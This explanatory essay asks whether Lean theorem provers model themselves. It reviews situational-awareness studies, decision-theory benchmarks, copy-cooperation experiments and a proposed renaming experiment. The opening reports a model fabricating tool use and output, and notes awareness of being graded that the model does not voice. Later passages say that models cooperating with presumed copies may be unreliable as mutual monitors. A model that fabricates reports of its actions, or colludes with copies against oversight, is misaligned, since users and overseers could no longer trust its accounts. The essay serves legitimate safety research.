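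Anthropic's measurements on Mythos 5 are more directly relevant to provers, since a prover trained by reinforcement learning also has a grader. Anthropic found that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment, and that the model did not always put this awareness into words. The model could also be wrong about its situation. Anthropic sent it 500 requests that needed a tool it did not have, such as requests to run code or read a file. It led the user to believe that it had used a tool, and made up the output, in 13 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. This may be dishonesty more than ignorance, but anyone relying on a prover's account of what it did should worry about both.

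Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge all this shows. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. A model that recognises a public benchmark may only remember it, and a model that describes its behaviour may be repeating a learned response. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset also rise moderately with general ability, so it is unclear what the dataset measures. In a study whose methods the review praises, models failed tasks that required awareness of their situation. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tries to separate some of the abilities that earlier tests mixed together. It compares a model's stated abilities with its actual performance, and separately checks whether the model recognises its own output and whether its self-description stays stable.

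The dispute is mostly about whether models have access to their own workings. A prover needs much less than that to apply a theorem to itself. Knowing that it is a neural network, that Lean checks its proofs and that its operators run many copies of it would be enough. A model can learn these facts from the web or from its prompt.

### Models on Newcomb's problem and their own copies

The best measurements of how models reason about agents like themselves come from decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems in 2024. Its successor, DTBench, contains 537 questions, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as those about what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation, and a model that guesses gets 40 per cent of them right. The other 130 ask what the model itself favours.

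*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gets 98 per cent of the 407 questions right. Many of the questions involve accurate predictions of a model's own behaviour or dealings with near copies, so it is too late for a problem-setter to keep this theory from a current general model. The same researchers found that models are still well short of perfect at keeping their probabilities on conceptual questions consistent, which logical inductors do in the limit.

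On the questions without correct answers, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that understood the decision theories better were also more likely to agree with evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models, and also found that both scores rise when a model spends more computation on its answer. The test scores agreement only with the evidential and causal theories, so it can't detect a preference for functional decision theory, which also recommends taking one box. When researchers asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol outright which theory was correct, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

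Nobody knows why the preference grows with ability. Two possible causes are better reasoning and training text from online forums where functional and updateless decision theory have many supporters. The answers also change easily with the prompt. In one informal test, Fable 5 took two boxes by default and one box when told to ignore what philosophers think.

Training can also shift a model's preference from evidential towards causal decision theory. In one experiment, researchers had Kimi K2.6 play a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned nothing, while a defector who met a cooperator earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers compared groups of the model's answers and reinforced those that scored above their group's average. If half the group cooperates, cooperators average 0 and defectors average 1, so training favours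 defection, even though everyone earns nothing once the whole group defects. After training, 24 of the model's answers to the 130 DTBench questions had moved from evidential to causal, and two had moved in the opposite direction. The setting was artificial, and nobody has measured how large this effect is in ordinary training.

A model could hold these opinions without acting on them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how models act by having nine of them play a Prisoner's Dilemma and telling each one how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every recent model defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout.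 Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, its highest rate, and never cooperated above that.

Kundu and colleagues model this by supposing that a player considering a switch expects the other to make the same switch with probability b. With Critch's payoffs, a player who starts from mutual defection earns 1 by staying there. Switching earns 2 with probability b and otherwise 0, an average of 2b, so it is better on average when b is above one half.

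FairBot would not cooperate on such grounds without a proof, but these models did. They also judged the evidence poorly. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and models that read another model's reasoning tended to rate themselves as highly similar to it. An agent that cooperates this readily with anything it believes is a copy of itself is easy to exploit, and such agents may be hard to use as monitors of one another.

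### Why good decisions do not require a self-model

Informally, the theorem behind problem MAIS-02 is that capable agents must contain a model of the world. This might suggest that a capable prover must contain a model of itself, since it is part of the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an environment as a set of variables that influence one another. An agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its score depends on the decision and the variables. Experimenters then intervene, for example by fixing a variable or flipping its value, and they may choose among interventions at random. They tell the agent which intervention or mixture of interventions is in force. The agent's *regret*, δ, is the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible.

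- If δ is zero under every such mixture, the agent's decisions determine exactly which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, among all those that affect the score.
- If δ is small, they determine this approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to δ.
- In the other direction, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out the best decision under each intervention, and a slightly inaccurate model costs it only a little.

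The results hold for almost all environments. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. No decision would reveal such a variable, because the best choice never depends on it.

The recovered model describes the environment but not the agent. The theorem assumes that the decision does not change the variables that affect the score, so the agent enters only as the source of the decisions. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to agents whose actions do change the environment, but even then the model would include the agent's effects and not how the agent works.

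The word "contain" is also weaker than it sounds. A printed table listing the best treatment for every intervention would satisfy the theorem, because someone could reconstruct the causal model from it. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

The theorem also requires that changes in the environment change the best decision. This condition fails when a prover receives a complete statement φ and a fixed kernel checks its proof, since a valid proof of φ is the best answer however often φ comes up. So the theorem does not even imply that this prover has a causal model of anything.

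The theorem does apply to the prover in some tasks. Suppose the prover must choose one of two lemmas to give to a copy of itself. The operators will give the copy a long run with probability α and a short run otherwise. The copy can prove lemma A only in a long run, while its chance of proving lemma B is the same in either. If the prover always makes the better choice, and switches from B to A at α = 0.25, then it acts as if the copy is four times as likely to prove A in a long run as it is to prove B. Its choices carry information about a program with its own weights. They would carry the same information about a different program that it had studied, so the prover need not recognise the copy as a copy of itself.

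*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents that can achieve goals with many steps. One can estimate from their choices how likely each action is to lead to each result. Levine notes that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so it halves when goals are four times as long. An agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without this knowledge. A prover that submits one proof and gets one verdict is in the one-step case. Claude agents that work for weeks on a formalisation are closer to the many-step case, and they probably need to know how their files, tools and fellow agents behave. Their own limits, such as how much text they can take in at once, would come under the theorem only if the task's designers counted them as part of the environment.

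### One theorem under two sets of names

Theory leaves open what a trained prover uses when it works on a problem about agents. An experiment could find out by posing the same theorem twice. Here is a very simple theorem about trust. One agent trusts another if it approves every numbered action that the other approves, and the theorem says that trust passes along a chain:

```lean
structure Agent where
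  approves : Nat → Bool

def Trusts (a b : Agent) : Prop :=
  ∀ n, b.approves n = true → a.approves n = true

theorem trust_chain (a b c : Agent)
    (h : Trusts a b) (k : Trusts b c) : Trusts a c :=
  fun n p => h n (k n p)
```

And here it is with neutral names:

```lean
structure K where
  f : Nat → Bool

def R (x y : K) : Prop :=
  ∀ n, y.f n = true → x.f n = true

theorem t (x y z : K)
    (h : R x y) (k : R y z) : R x z :=
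  fun n p => h n (k n p)
```

The last lines are identical, and the kernel accepts both. Without the names, this is the fact that if one set contains a second and the second contains a third, then the first contains the third. A solver can prove it without any concept of an agent.

Researchers would run a prover on many such pairs, with harder theorems, and compare how often it succeeds. Words like "agent" and "successor" might help or hinder the prover for reasons unrelated to the mathematics, so researchers would also need a control, such as theorems about ordered sets with the same words added. If the words raise success on theorems about trust but not on the control, the prover is probably using knowledge about agents.

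Success rates could still miss the effect, so the researchers would also read the prover's written reasoning. If the prover discusses AI systems, or itself, when the statement mentions only K and R, it has recognised the subject from the structure, much as the fine-tuned models recognised Paris behind City 50337. If it doesn't discuss them, that would be only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the subject, since Anthropic found that models do not always express their awareness of being tested.

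The internal comparison would use *probes*, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a network's activations. A network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello is a good precedent. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. Researchers could similarly look for the concept "AI system" in a prover while the prover works on the neutral version, suppress that concept, and see whether the proofs fail. They would need another probe to distinguish "an AI system" from "this AI system", which would be much harder to build because text about Claude in the training data could trigger it without any self-recognition.

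The theorems would have to be new, because a model that has seen Löb's theorem many times will recognise it under any names, and its success would show only that it remembers the theorem. The experiment would also need many theorems. If neutral names lowered the success rate from 65 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 1,500 theorems per group, with different theorems in each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. They would need fewer if they gave the same theorems to separate copies of the model under both sets of names, but agent foundations has few formal theorems to draw on.

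*Pythagoras-Prover* comes with a related benchmark, MiniF2F-ALF, which systematically alters the formal statements in a standard test to see whether a prover's skill carries over to close variants. Those alterations produce different statements, whereas renaming leaves the mathematics unchanged, so any difference in performance after renaming would be due to the names.

### What a problem-setter can withhold

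Someone who wants theorems about agents, and would rather not prompt the prover to think about itself, has several options.

| Choice | What it withholds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Send only the formal statement | The purpose of the problem and the English explanation | The prover cannot warn that the statement misses the intended meaning |
| Use neutral names | The associations of words such as "successor" | People find the statement and proof harder to read |
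| Accept only a proof | The prover's comments and suggestions, from the people who use the proof | People learn little from failed attempts |
| Use a prover trained without general text | Most knowledge about AI, people and decision theory | Probably a large loss of ability, of unknown size |

Sending a prover only the formal statement takes little effort, but it can do serious harm in agent foundations, where definitions are often wrong. If a prover is told that people want an agent others cannot exploit, it could point out that a program which always defects meets their definition, whereas a prover given only the symbols will prove the theorem and stop. Sending only the statement also fails to hide the prover's situation if the rest of the input reveals it, for example through a system prompt that contains the model's name and a tool called "submit_proof". Those details reveal more about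 the prover's situation than the theorem does, and the operators can often remove them without affecting the mathematics.

A program can replace the original names with neutral ones before the prover starts and restore them once the kernel has accepted the proof, so people check the readable version. The names in Mathlib should stay as they are, since finding the right lemma in the library is central to a prover's work. Judging by City 50337, though, a capable model will often work out what the neutral names stand for.

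Accepting only a proof protects people from a prover's arguments and proposals, as Alice's box did, but it does not limit what the prover knows. It also conflicts with another safeguard, reading the prover's reasoning. Levine writes that investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about what they were doing. Operators who delete a prover's reasoning lose this evidence. They could keep the reasoning for a separate group of monitors and pass only the checked proof to the mathematicians, but the monitors would then be exposed to whatever the reasoning contains.

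A prover trained without general text would come closest to what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. It would have seen no textbook accounts of Newcomb's problem and no news about AI companies. Somebody would still have to translate every problem into Lean for it, and its developers would have to check their training data for more than explicit mentions of people and AI. *Connecting the Dots* chose its experiments because developers might censor dangerous facts in the training data but leave hints from which a model could recover them. Comments in Mathlib and the grader in reinforcement learning are two sources of hints. Problems about provers and kernels would be a third, and nobody could remove those hints without removing the problems.
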